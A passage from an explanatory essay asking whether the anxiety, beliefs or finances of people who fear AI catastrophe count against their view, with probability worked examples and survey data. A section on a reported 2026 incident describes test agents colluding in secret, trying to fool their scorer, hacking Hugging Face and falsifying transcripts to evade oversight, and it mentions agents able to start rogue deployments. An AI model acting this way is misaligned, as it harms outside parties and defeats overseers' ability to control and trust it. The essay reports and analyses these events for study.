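The dispute matters less for AI than it seems to. Nobody had a machine more capable than humanity in 1844 or 1954, so surviving those years is no evidence about superintelligence. The argument from observer selection can only remove a bad reason for thinking we are safe. It gives no reason to think we are in danger, and someone could use it in the same way to defend Martin's prediction of a flood.

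### Evangelical, climate and AI warnings

In a 2022 essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies tried to classify concern about AI by comparing people who hold it with two other groups that predict disaster, American evangelicals and climate scientists. Evangelicals who expect the end soon rely on a method with no record of success. Climate scientists describe causes that anyone can study. Of 17 projections from climate models published since 1970, all correctly predicted warming, and 10 matched the observed rate.

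The essay put concern about AI nearer to evangelical belief. AI researchers had a history of promising too much. A British government report complained of this in 1973, and Japan spent $850 million on an AI project that ended in disappointment in 1992. The AI story also includes a sudden break with history and resembles Christian prophecy in details such as new bodies and a virtual heaven. The writer therefore thought the philosopher Toby Ord was wrong to put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 10 per cent for AI and 0.1 per cent for climate change, and that effective altruists should prioritise climate change over AI. The writer was 95 per cent sure of the religious parallel, but unsure how much it should count.

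The evidence about broken promises does not fully support the essay's argument. Researchers who promised thinking machines by 1980 were wrong about how soon AI would work, which is a reason to distrust early dates but not to think that AI would be safe once it worked. The essay also appeared shortly before ChatGPT, and one reader pointed out that many recent forecasts had erred in the other direction, since AI had beaten a champion at the board game Go and passed various tests sooner than forecasters expected.

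Another reader, who had worked on climate for almost ten years, answered that climate activists also have strong apocalyptic habits, which scholars have studied. He also thought the essay was comparing different things. In both fields, intermediate predictions have come true, such as rising temperatures and improving AI, but the final catastrophe has not happened. If apocalyptic language is a reason to trust AI researchers less, it should lower trust in climate warnings as well. The writer replied that the AI story copies particular religious ideas, such as heaven, more than climate talk does. That is partly fair, but the idea of heaven corresponds to people's hopes for AI, and the writer was trying to discredit their fears.

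A third reader noted that climate scientists, at least in their official work, mostly don't predict human extinction, so the essay had compared a moderate claim about the climate with an extreme one about AI. A forecast of worse heatwaves and floods is closer to a forecast that AI will put people out of work or help criminals commit fraud. The climate equivalent of the AI-doom view is that warming will kill everyone, and anyone who claims this has the same trouble finding a past case to point to.

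## Does the psychology of believers count against what they believe?

The psychology of believers counts only slightly against what they believe. If anxious people accept warnings about AI more readily than calm people do, an anxious person's belief is weaker evidence of danger than a calm person's, but it still isn't evidence of safety. The believer's state of mind also matters less once other people have checked the reasoning for themselves. The debunking claim, that the AI-doom view is false or groundless because it comes from anxiety or a religious impulse, needs much more support than this.

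### Causes and reasons

Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to judge a claim by its origin instead of by the case for it. The chemist August Kekulé said he worked out the ring structure of benzene after dozing by the fire and dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. He was right about the structure, even though daydreaming is an unreliable method in chemistry.

In a 1941 essay, the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis described the related habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining how he became so silly, instead of refuting him. Lewis called this Bulverism, after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. In Lewis's story, Bulver learned the habit at the age of five, when he heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man."

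Lewis gave the example of a man who has done his accounts and thinks he has a large balance at the bank. Someone who suspects wishful thinking has to check the figures, because studying the man's psychology won't show whether they are right. If the figures are wrong, wishful thinking may explain the mistake. Cegłowski criticised the people who accept the premises about superintelligence, but he also disputed the premises themselves, which is the equivalent of checking the figures. The LessWrong post that matches fears about AI to psychiatric diagnoses comes much closer to Bulverism.

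Lewis did not think that having a cause discredits a belief. In a passage that a reader quotes in a comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), he says that all beliefs have causes, and that a reason is a special kind of cause. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good ground for it. So a critic who has found a cause of someone's belief still has to show that it is the wrong kind of cause.

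The bank account example also has a limit. Anyone can redo a man's accounts in an hour, but nobody can yet settle how dangerous superintelligence would be, and most people don't have time to try. If you couldn't see the man's figures, it would be sensible to ask whether he was drunk when he added them up. This is why philosophers have tried to work out when the origin of a belief counts against it.

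### The debunking argument, step by step

The philosopher Guy Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the argument its clearest form. His subject is moral beliefs that may be products of evolution, but he says that the same form applies to any belief. It needs a causal premise, about what explains the belief, and an epistemic premise, that this cause is "off track", meaning that it doesn't follow the truth. Applied to the AI-doom view, the argument runs like this:

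1. Anxiety explains why people hold the AI-doom view.
2. Anxiety is off track, because it would produce the belief whether or not AI was dangerous.
3. Someone who learns that an off-track process explains her belief is no longer justified in holding it.
4. So people who hold the AI-doom view, and know where it came from, are not justified in holding it.
5. So the AI-doom view is false.

Critics who prefer the religious version can replace "anxiety" with "a wish for salvation" or "a need for meaning".

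The first premise is much stronger than it looks. Every belief has some off-track causes in its history. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, which is no reason to doubt relativity. For the argument to work, the off-track cause must explain the belief so fully that no process that tracks the truth contributed to it. Suppose a nervous patient nags her doctor into ordering a scan, and the scan shows a tumour. Her nerves led to the scan, but she believes she has a tumour because the scan shows one.

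The survey evidence does not come close to supporting a premise this strong. Neuroticism has at most a weak link with negative views of AI. In the hypothetical population with a correlation of 0.2, more than a third of the people who held the AI-doom view were calmer than the median adult, so unusual anxiety can't be what convinced them. A weak average link also doesn't show what convinced the anxious believers, who may have followed the same argument as everyone else.

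An experiment could test the premise more directly. Researchers would write two versions of the argument for AI catastrophe, one as good as they could make it and one with an obvious hole, and randomly assign each participant one version. If 60 per cent of anxious people accepted the good version and 58 per cent accepted the bad one, the quality of the argument would barely affect whether they accepted it, and their anxiety might explain most of their acceptance. If the figures were 60 and 25 per cent, anxious people would be responding to reasons, even if they accepted both versions more readily than calm people did.

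Sankar's complaint that the prophecies came before the technology is another attempt to support the first premise. But a prediction can come from reasoning about a technology that doesn't exist yet, so an early date is poor evidence of a religious impulse. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, and he worried early on about the weapons it might make possible. His example doesn't show that early predictions are usually right.

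Even when anxiety produced a belief, something else may sustain it now. Kahane discusses the suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. The disease might have led Marx to look for good reasons, which might then have sustained the belief. Or it might have led him to accept any reason that suited his mood, in which case his reasons were only rationalisations. We can tell the two apart by watching how people respond to a good objection.

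There is a little evidence of this kind about AI. In the early 2000s many people who feared AI expected a fast take-off, in which a system goes from roughly human ability to vastly superhuman ability within days or months. In his later notes to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben Garfinkel says that the arguments for this had significant gaps, and that a number of people became much more sympathetic to slow take-offs after others published arguments for them. If their beliefs had come from dread alone, a better argument about the pace of progress shouldn't have changed their minds. But most of these people went on worrying about AI, so a critic could reply that they had changed their minds only about a detail.

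### Is anxiety off track?

Whether the second premise is true depends on which psychological mechanism the critic has in mind. If people believed in an AI catastrophe because it eased their fear of death or gave their lives a purpose, the belief would be off track in Kahane's sense, since it would comfort them equally whether or not AI was dangerous. Kahane compares such cases to a doting mother who would admire anything her son did.

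Threat sensitivity is different, because it can respond to real dangers as well as imaginary ones. Suppose a smoke alarm sounds during 99 per cent of fires and, because toast sets it off, 20 per cent of breakfasts. Hearing it should make you think a fire more likely, though not very likely if you have just put bread in the toaster. Similarly, if an anxious person notices real dangers sooner than her friends, but also imagines some, her belief is still evidence unless she becomes equally alarmed about everything. Kahane lists pessimism as a distorting influence, along with vanity and self-interest, but a distorted judgement can still respond to the facts.

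### Doubting one's own judgement

The third premise is the most plausible, and Kahane defends it with the case of someone who decides what to believe by tossing a coin. Once she realises how she formed the belief, she can't reasonably keep it. But he distinguishes whether her belief is justified from whether it could be. Marx's skin disease might discredit his own conviction and still leave a good argument that someone else could use.

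That reply works only where people have reasons for their beliefs. Kahane thinks debunking has most force where people have run out of reasons and are relying on intuition, as they often do in ethics. The case for AI catastrophe consists mostly of factual claims, so debunking has less force against it. But two people can agree on every premise and still give p(doom) estimates of 5 per cent and 30 per cent, and neither can derive the number from anything. Temperament could easily account for the difference, so critics would have a stronger case against the numbers than against the whole view.

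In "Higher-Order Evidence" (2010), the philosopher David Christensen examines how people should respond to evidence about their own reliability. He imagines a junior doctor who diagnoses a patient and then learns from a nurse that he himself has been awake for 36 hours. Although the patient's symptoms haven't changed and the doctor may have reasoned perfectly, Christensen thinks the doctor should lose some confidence in the diagnosis until he has rechecked his work.

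White and some other philosophers argue against such conclusions. If the doctor read the symptoms correctly, they support the diagnosis as well as they did before the nurse spoke, and it seems odd for him to discard good evidence because he is tired. But a doctor who has made a mistake feels much the same as one who hasn't, so Christensen's advice is safer in practice. It also limits how much confidence the doctor should lose. If exhausted doctors are right 70 per cent of the time, he should be about 70 per cent confident in his diagnosis, and he has no reason to conclude that the patient is well.

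Marta, the accountant who gives AI a 15 per cent chance of killing everyone by 2040, could take the same advice. Suppose her diary of worries lists 40 dangers to which she gave a chance of about 15 per cent, and two of them came true. She should then suspect that when she says 15 per cent, the true chance is usually about 5. The correction would be rough, because most of those worries were about her health or her job, and people may judge familiar dangers better or worse than unfamiliar ones. Even a 5 per cent chance of everyone dying is frightening. A calm colleague who kept such a diary might find that his estimates had been too low.

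The last step of the argument, from "not justified" to "false", fails. Kahane says that debunking arguments can remove the support for a belief but provide none for its opposite, beyond making the opposite look better by comparison. If someone chose a lottery number because of a dream, her confidence is unjustified, but her ticket is as likely to win as any other.

### What a believer's temperament does to the evidence

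Probability can show how much an anxious person's belief is worth as evidence. Suppose you think some claim of danger has a 10 per cent chance of being true before you look at the arguments. Calm people believe such a claim with probability 0.4 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. Anxious people are more likely to believe it either way, with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. Nobody has measured these numbers, but they fit the idea that anxious people notice real dangers and also imagine many others.

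Out of 1,000 claims like this one, 100 will be true and 900 false. A calm person will believe 40 of the true ones and 90 of the false ones, so 40 of the 130 claims she believes, or about 31 per cent, will be true. An anxious person will believe 60 of the true ones and 360 of the false ones, so 60 of the 420 claims she believes, or about 14 per cent, will be true.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of each piece of evidence by how much more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false.

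| What you hear | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Your probability moves from 10% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calm person believes it | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 31% |
| An anxious person believes it | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 14% |
| A calm person disbelieves it | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 7% |
| An anxious person disbelieves it | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 7% |

If you start by giving the claim a 10 per cent chance of being true, hearing that a seemingly calm person believes it should raise your estimate to 31 per cent. If you then learn that she is anxious, your estimate should fall to 14 per cent. Critics are right that this large fall matters, but your estimate is still higher than it was before you heard about her belief. Even someone who believes every warning she hears would leave it at 10 per cent, because her belief would be equally likely whether the claim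 was true or false.

An anxious person's belief could lower your estimate below 10 per cent only if anxious people were more likely to believe false warnings than true ones. They would then be like a friend whose share tips are so bad that you can profit by doing the opposite. Nothing in the research on neuroticism suggests that anxious people judge warnings this badly.

Discovering that a believer is anxious should take you below 10 per cent if your starting figure already depended on believers you thought were calm. If you reached 10 per cent because one supposedly calm person believed the claim, you must have been at about 2.7 per cent before you heard from her. If she turns out to be anxious, you should go down to about 4 per cent. Many people's views about AI probably rest on the opinions of others in this way, so they have some reason to care what those others are like.

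### Believers who influenced one another

There is usually more than one believer to consider. Suppose that ten anxious people believe the claim, and each reached that view independently. If each person's belief has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio is about 58, which would raise your probability that the claim is true from 10 per cent to about 87 per cent.

That result assumes that the ten people reached their views independently. If one of them read a frightening essay and the other nine took her word for it, the ten beliefs contain no more information than hers alone, and the estimate should be 14 per cent. The calculation also has to include people who heard the same warning and weren't convinced. If five of ten independent anxious people believe the claim and five don't, the evidence cancels out exactly and the estimate stays at 10 per cent. Counting believers inside the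 AI safety community leaves out most of the people who weren't convinced, since they had little reason to join.

Members of that community have heavily influenced one another. Many read the same essays by Yudkowsky, and Taylor says that people discouraged her from publishing her own estimate of when powerful AI would arrive. Where that happens, outsiders hear the same few prominent estimates repeatedly. But Hubinger's estimate is far below Yudkowsky's, so he is unlikely to have simply copied it. Hinton became afraid after a career building neural networks, so his opinion is probably more independent than that of someone who encountered the idea on LessWrong.

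Influence doesn't always make a group's agreement worthless. If Marta adds up a column of figures and her colleague merely repeats her total, we learn nothing new, but if he checks every line before agreeing, his agreement is real evidence, even though he would never have looked at the column without her. The value of a group's agreement depends on whether people passed on their reasons or only their conclusions, and whether those who received the reasons looked for faults in them. Someone who would lose all her friends by finding a fault is a poor checker, whatever her temperament.

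The same goes for people who dismiss the danger. Investors who know one another, back the same companies and read the same posts on X may repeat a single opinion many times.

### When you have examined the argument yourself

In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a LessWrong post from December 2007, Yudkowsky asks what changes when you know why people believe a claim as well as who they are. He imagines that Arthur hears a surprising statement about rocks from a famous geologist and thinks it 90 per cent likely. When a 14-year-old delinquent with occasional psychotic episodes makes an equally surprising statement, Arthur gives it 10 per cent. These estimates are reasonable as long as neither speaker gives reasons.

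Now suppose each gives Arthur a full technical case that he can follow, and the two cases are equally good. The geologist's reputation should then count for very little. It mattered because it was a sign that the speaker probably had good reasons, and Arthur can now see the reasons. In Yudkowsky's terms, the argument screens off the authority. Psychotic episodes count far more heavily against a witness than ordinary anxiety does, so if the argument can screen off psychotic episodes, it can also screen off a high neuroticism score.

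One reader objected that Yudkowsky could have swapped the words and shown equally well that authority screens off argument. But the influence runs in one direction. The facts about rocks affect which arguments are good, and good arguments affect what a competent geologist believes. Once you know the argument, you learn little more about the rocks from the geologist's belief, whereas if you know only the belief, you still have to guess at the argument.

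The screening is seldom complete, though. An expert may know of evidence against a claim that the argument for it leaves out, so her disbelief should worry you even if you can't find a flaw in the argument. Arthur also has to understand the argument. If he can't tell a good technical argument from a fluent one, he should keep giving weight to who the speaker is. The AI case is long and draws on several subjects, so most readers can judge only some of its steps and have to trust other people about the rest.

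When people do have to trust someone's judgment, that person's track record is better evidence than their temperament. In a post on how far people should defer to Yudkowsky, Garfinkel considers whether Yudkowsky's past confidence was reasonable given the arguments he had at the time. Garfinkel concludes that assigning a very high probability to a fast take-off would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s. That gives readers a reason to trust Yudkowsky's probability estimates less, regardless of his temperament.

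If you have examined the argument yourself, the concern is your own temperament rather than the speaker's. An anxious reader may be convinced by weak arguments for doom, and an optimistic one by weak objections to them. Both are in the position of Christensen's doctor, and both can check their judgment by asking whether they would accept the same reasoning for the opposite conclusion.

### Motives for disbelief

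Kahane notes that debunking explanations may be available for both sides of a dispute. Temperament, friends and financial interests may also influence people who think AI is safe. Extinction is horrible to contemplate, and people can avoid contemplating it by not believing it will happen. Experiments by Lifshin and colleagues provide tentative evidence of this, since people who didn't believe in an immortal soul were less willing than those who did to accept a scientific article that predicted the end of the world.

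Optimism is another possible motive for doubting that an AI catastrophe is coming. In a 1980 study, the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked students to compare their chances of various events with those of their classmates. On average, the students thought they were less likely than others to get divorced or have a heart attack, and more likely to enjoy their first job. But the study measured optimism about oneself relative to other people. Everyone would die together in an AI catastrophe, so this bias doesn't directly explain why anyone would doubt that one is coming.

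*On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) surveyed an international sample of 543 people to look for a bias specific to AI, "AI pessimism aversion", which it defined as an overly optimistic view of AI's benefits that neglects its dangers. People who felt in control of their own lives tended to have more positive attitudes to AI, and pessimism aversion statistically accounted for part of that link. The researchers had expected people who dislike taking risks to score lower on pessimism aversion, but the two traits seemed more or less unrelated.

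This study can't support an argument against people who dismiss AI risk. Its new measure overlapped strongly with single questions about whether people viewed AI positively or negatively, so it may mostly record how much they like AI. The survey seems to have asked everything at one time, which leaves unclear whether a sense of control makes people more optimistic about AI or something else produces both. The definition also repeats Bulver's method, this time on optimists, because calling a view of AI "overly" optimistic requires already knowing how much optimism the facts justify. If AI turns out to be safe, people with high scores were right.

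Money is a more concrete motive. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and Sankar's company, Palantir, sells AI software, so strict rules on AI could cost both men a great deal. People who warn about AI can have financial interests too. Some draw salaries from organisations that exist to prevent the danger, a point Andreessen made about his "Baptists". Anthropic's position is the strangest, because it sells the technology that its own staff describe as a possible cause of extinction. Describing AI as that powerful might attract investors or bring regulation, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

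The same probability calculation applies to financial motives as to anxiety. Suppose that an employee whose fortune depends on AI has a 0.2 probability of believing the warning if it is true and 0.02 if it is false. If you initially give the warning a 10 per cent chance of being true, her disbelief lowers that only to about 8 per cent, because she would probably disbelieve it either way. Her belief would raise it to about 53 per cent, because she had a financial reason to reject the warning.

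This is why people found Coxon's resignation impressive, but they gave him too much credit. Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI, so his belief was less surprising than it would have been in a typical employee with stock to lose. He may also have gained a clear conscience and a large audience.

People often hold on to a belief by deciding that those who disagree are biased. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) examines this habit. The difficulty is that the people dismissing others may be biased too. In research by the psychologist Emily Pronin and colleagues, people rated themselves as less prone to a range of biases than the average American, which can't be true of most of them. A critic who discounts anxious believers therefore needs some reason to think that his own side is less biased, and feeling unbiased isn't one. The two sides may not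 be equally biased, but finding out requires measuring both. So far, researchers have put more effort into studying the personalities of people who dislike AI than the finances of people who praise it.

### Worry about a danger that is real

Climate change offers a partial test of this charge, because the danger is well established and people differ in how much they worry about it. If anxious people also tend to worry more about the climate, a link between temperament and worry can't by itself show that a danger is imaginary.

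The psychology of believers does seem to count against what they believe. Climate anxiety, for example, tends to be higher in people who are high in neuroticism. According to idw's press release *Study* (2025), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, by psychologists at Leipzig University and TU Dortmund University found that women, younger people, people on the political left and people with deep concerns about the future were more prone to climate anxiety. So were people who often encountered the consequences of climate change or information about it. A critic could use the first part of that list to dismiss the worriers as a type. But the link with exposure to climate change suggests that some of them are responding to what they have seen, although anxious people may also go looking for bad news.

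*A meta-analysis on the relationship between climate anxiety and wellbeing* (Gago, Sargisson and Milfont, 2024) combined 60 results from 25 studies and found a correlation of −0.296 between the two, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.360 to −0.230. People with more climate anxiety tended to feel somewhat worse, and climate anxiety accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in well-being. The link was stronger in studies that measured signs of mental ill health. Some of it comes from the climate anxiety questionnaire, which asks whether thoughts about climate change disturb people's sleep and concentration. Anyone who sleeps badly for any reason is likely to score worse on both measures.

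The definition of climate anxiety also matters. In Carbon Brief's *What is climate anxiety?*, Kühner, a psychologist behind the Leipzig and Dortmund meta-analysis, says the American Psychological Association's description covers any anxiety or worry related to climate change, which includes both a farmer mildly worried about rainfall and a student too anxious to get out of bed.

In *Do neuroticism and efficacy beliefs moderate the relationship between climate change worry and mental well-being?*, Ogunbode, Salmela-Aro and colleagues (2024) used survey data from six European countries to examine whether neuroticism affects how closely climate worry is associated with poor well-being. Someone could be too neurotic to cope well with the worry and still be right to worry. Distress over climate change also tends to be greater in people with more severe mental health problems, which is a good reason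 to offer them help but no reason to doubt temperature records.

Critics of climate science have dismissed worry about global warming as hysteria, much as people now dismiss worry about AI. In 2013 the psychologists Bas Verplanken and Deborah Roy responded to talk of "global warming hysteria" by surveying people who habitually worried about the environment. They found that this habit had almost no correlation with pathological worry in general, and that habitual worriers tended to be imaginative and open to new ideas. The result differs from the link with neuroticism because the measures differ, since a person can think about the climate every day without losing sleep over it. Verplanken and Roy concluded that worrying about ecology is a constructive response to a serious problem. But the evidence that the problem is serious came from climate scientists, and a personality test could not have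 provided it.

A link between anxiety and worry about AI would be weak evidence for or against the AI-doom view, because anxious people worry more about both real dangers and harmless things, such as radiation from mobile phone masts. Suppose researchers would find a link between anxiety and worry for 90 per cent of real dangers and 95 per cent of imaginary ones. Someone who put the chance that the AI danger is real at 10 per cent would then lower it to about 9.5 per cent on learning of the link for AI. To justify a bigger reduction, a critic would have to show that the link is much rarer when the danger is real. That would require a good number of past alarms whose outcomes are now known, along with measurements of who believed each one at the time and how anxious they were before they heard of it.

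## Which parts of the case for AI risk can be checked whoever makes it?

Anyone can check much of the early part of the case for AI catastrophe, but not yet the last step. The case has four steps: AI systems keep getting more capable, they pursue aims their makers didn't intend, people fail to notice or stop them, and the damage is catastrophic and permanent. Test results and documented incidents provide evidence about the first three steps. No such catastrophe has happened, so estimates of the last step rest on prior assumptions, and temperament can influence them more than it can influence estimates of the earlier steps.

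### Rising capabilities

Measurements of what AI can do don't depend much on the mood of the person making them, because a sceptic who gave the same tasks to the same models should get roughly the same results. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that the length of software tasks the best systems could complete in half of their attempts had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It measured a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that the models it tested completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth of the time in early 2024.

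If fear had inflated experts' expectations, AI should have progressed more slowly than they predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy* checked forecasts from a tournament in which experts competed with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier competitions. On 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both had underestimated AI progress. Kokotajlo's group, which is more worried than most, overestimated progress in 2025.

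The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued for years that language models make elementary mistakes when a problem differs from their training data, and that making the models larger won't fix this. He could be right even if test scores rise, because a system can pass a hacking exam and still fail at something a child can do. But he also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, so he evidently doesn't think unreliable AI is safe.

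Where the trend leads is a matter of opinion. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a small poll of 103 AI researchers, in which 52 per cent thought human-level general AI would need a fundamental breakthrough and 22 per cent thought it already existed. Answers also depend on how a question is worded. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest survey of researchers by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. The researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and an even chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so much of the 56-year gap probably comes from how the survey asked the two questions.

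### Unintended aims

The best evidence that AI systems can pursue aims nobody gave them comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in a few days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. A mistake in the test had given many of them tasks that no one could complete honestly. They looked for ways to fool the program that would score them, and attacked Hugging Face for clues about how that program worked. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined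 anyway.

These findings don't depend on how anxious the investigators are. Some of them had worked on AI risk for years, but OpenAI, which had reason to play the incident down, gave them the records and published its own report. The details are less certain because OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, and the three investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they called often unreliable. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI's terms and wanted the kind of access that air-accident investigators get.

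The incident's implications for a catastrophe are harder to judge. The agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI had set them to work on hacking, so their behaviour is weaker evidence of how an AI bookkeeper would act. But their actions fit the standard argument, because they broke into another company's computers and tried to tamper with their own records in pursuit of an ordinary goal. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious.

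OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so at most about 6 per cent used the message board, though many of the others may never have found it. Well over half of those that used it joined the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. That rules out a fault unique to OpenAI, but nobody can work out how often agents misbehave without knowing how many tasks they completed without trouble.

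### Failing oversight

Oversight failed for several days in July. The agents spent part of that time working out how to falsify the transcripts that would show what they had done. METR found falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never put in place the check that the agents were trying to get past.

The failure was temporary, however. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended, and investigators could reconstruct most of what had happened, partly because the agents had written out their reasoning. METR had also examined agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* is an apparently machine-written summary of that assessment. It gives as the central finding that the agents could plausibly have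 started small rogue deployments, meaning AI running without permission, but could not have made them withstand a determined effort to shut them down. If the summary is accurate, this is evidence that people could still have regained control over the systems of early 2026, but much weaker evidence about later systems.

People could also lose control without any agent escaping. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who runs a non-profit focused on large-scale AI risks, says we are handing AI more and more power as it automates the economy. Researchers can count the decisions that companies and armies delegate to AI. Whether that amounts to losing control depends on how easily people could take those decisions back, which is much harder to measure.

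### A catastrophe nobody can reverse

No test can show directly whether a loss of control would kill everyone. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, who now sees a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano knows the subject far better than most people, but readers can't check his judgement the way they could check a count of messages.

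In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable, or they become like religious arguments. Andreessen made a similar complaint, but researchers can test at least parts of the reasoning behind the prediction.

In one common story, an AI designs a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that building one requires the right sequence, temperature and order of assembly, and that the attempt would probably fail. Otherwise, he said, designing drugs would be very easy. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project thinks a much smarter system could trick a person into making and releasing the virus. Soares suggests the system could use an automated laboratory.

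Researchers can measure how much today's models help people with harmless versions of such laboratory work, and the results could strengthen or weaken Xing's objection. But both replies depend on what a system far more intelligent than any human could do, which researchers can't measure. Even a virus that killed 90 per cent of the world's 8.3 billion people would leave about 830 million alive, so anyone predicting extinction also has to explain what would happen to the survivors.

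Hinton called a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade not unreasonable, but said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The two remarks are compatible if his 10 per cent mostly expresses ignorance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability hides such ignorance. Its example is a die with a star on one side and three more sides that might have stars. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, but it could be as high as four in six.

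Someone could describe AI risk in the same way, by saying that the evidence supports at least a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and can't rule out a chance as high as 40 per cent. If each had to give one number, a gloomy person may choose one near the top of that range and a cheerful person one near the bottom, and neither would contradict the evidence.

Small changes in the wording of a question can also change estimates of extinction risk. The public's median estimate was 5 per cent under one wording and 1 in 15 million under another, a 750,000-fold difference. Experts' estimates may vary less with wording, but experts also have no record of past extinctions to check their estimates against.

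Disagreement about the last step alone can produce very different estimates. Suppose two people both give a 90 per cent chance that capabilities keep rising, an 80 per cent chance that systems then pursue dangerous aims, and a 50 per cent chance that oversight fails if they do. Both therefore put the chance of a serious loss of control at 36 per cent. If one thinks such a loss has a 50 per cent chance of ending in an irreversible catastrophe and the other thinks the chance is 1 per cent, their p(doom) estimates are 18 per cent and 0.36 per cent. Temperament could explain that whole difference, but so could different views about how hard it is to kill everyone.

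### What surveys of experts measure

Three studies give the best picture of what informed people believe about these risks. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a survey. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports the results of a University College London study. The smallest study is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. None of the three reports a measure of personality.

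| Study | Who took part | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 1,580 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences | The chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| UCL | AI researchers in more than 90 countries, who gave 3,718 answers | "What worries you most about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
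| Forecasting Research Institute | 11 worried and 11 sceptical people | The chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Final medians of 20% and 0.12% |

People often misquote the AI Impacts figure. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described it as roughly a 10 per cent chance that AI "kills us all". The survey question also covered disempowerment, so a respondent who expected everyone to survive under permanent machine rule could have given the same answer.

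Only 10 per cent of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited replied to its survey. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the survey exaggerates how common their view is. About 51 per cent of respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance. If such people were twice as likely as their colleagues to reply, they would make up about 34 per cent of the field. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that it tried to prevent this by obscuring the topic in its invitations, paying participants and sending many reminders. These steps couldn't stop people from leaving once they saw the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, read an earlier edition of the survey and declined to take part because many of the questions were written from a doomer's perspective.

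The survey probably also includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, so they don't reflect the incidents of 2026. According to Portfolio, the median had been 5 per cent a year earlier. Researchers' temperaments can't have changed that much in a year, although a different mix of people may have answered.

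Karanam's title asks whether AI researchers are concerned about an existential threat, and the subtitle answers that the survey "suggests not". The UCL result doesn't support that answer. A researcher who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance may still be more worried about the fake videos she sees every week. Another 4.0 per cent of the answers concerned alignment and control, which are central to the case for catastrophe. Still, more researchers named hype about AI (5.1 per cent) than named existential risk.

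The AI Impacts respondents ranked their worries in much the same way. Portfolio reports that 83 per cent thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. They also split almost evenly on whether AI should develop faster or slower than it does now. Many of them evidently think a catastrophe is possible without treating it as their main worry or wanting AI development to slow down.

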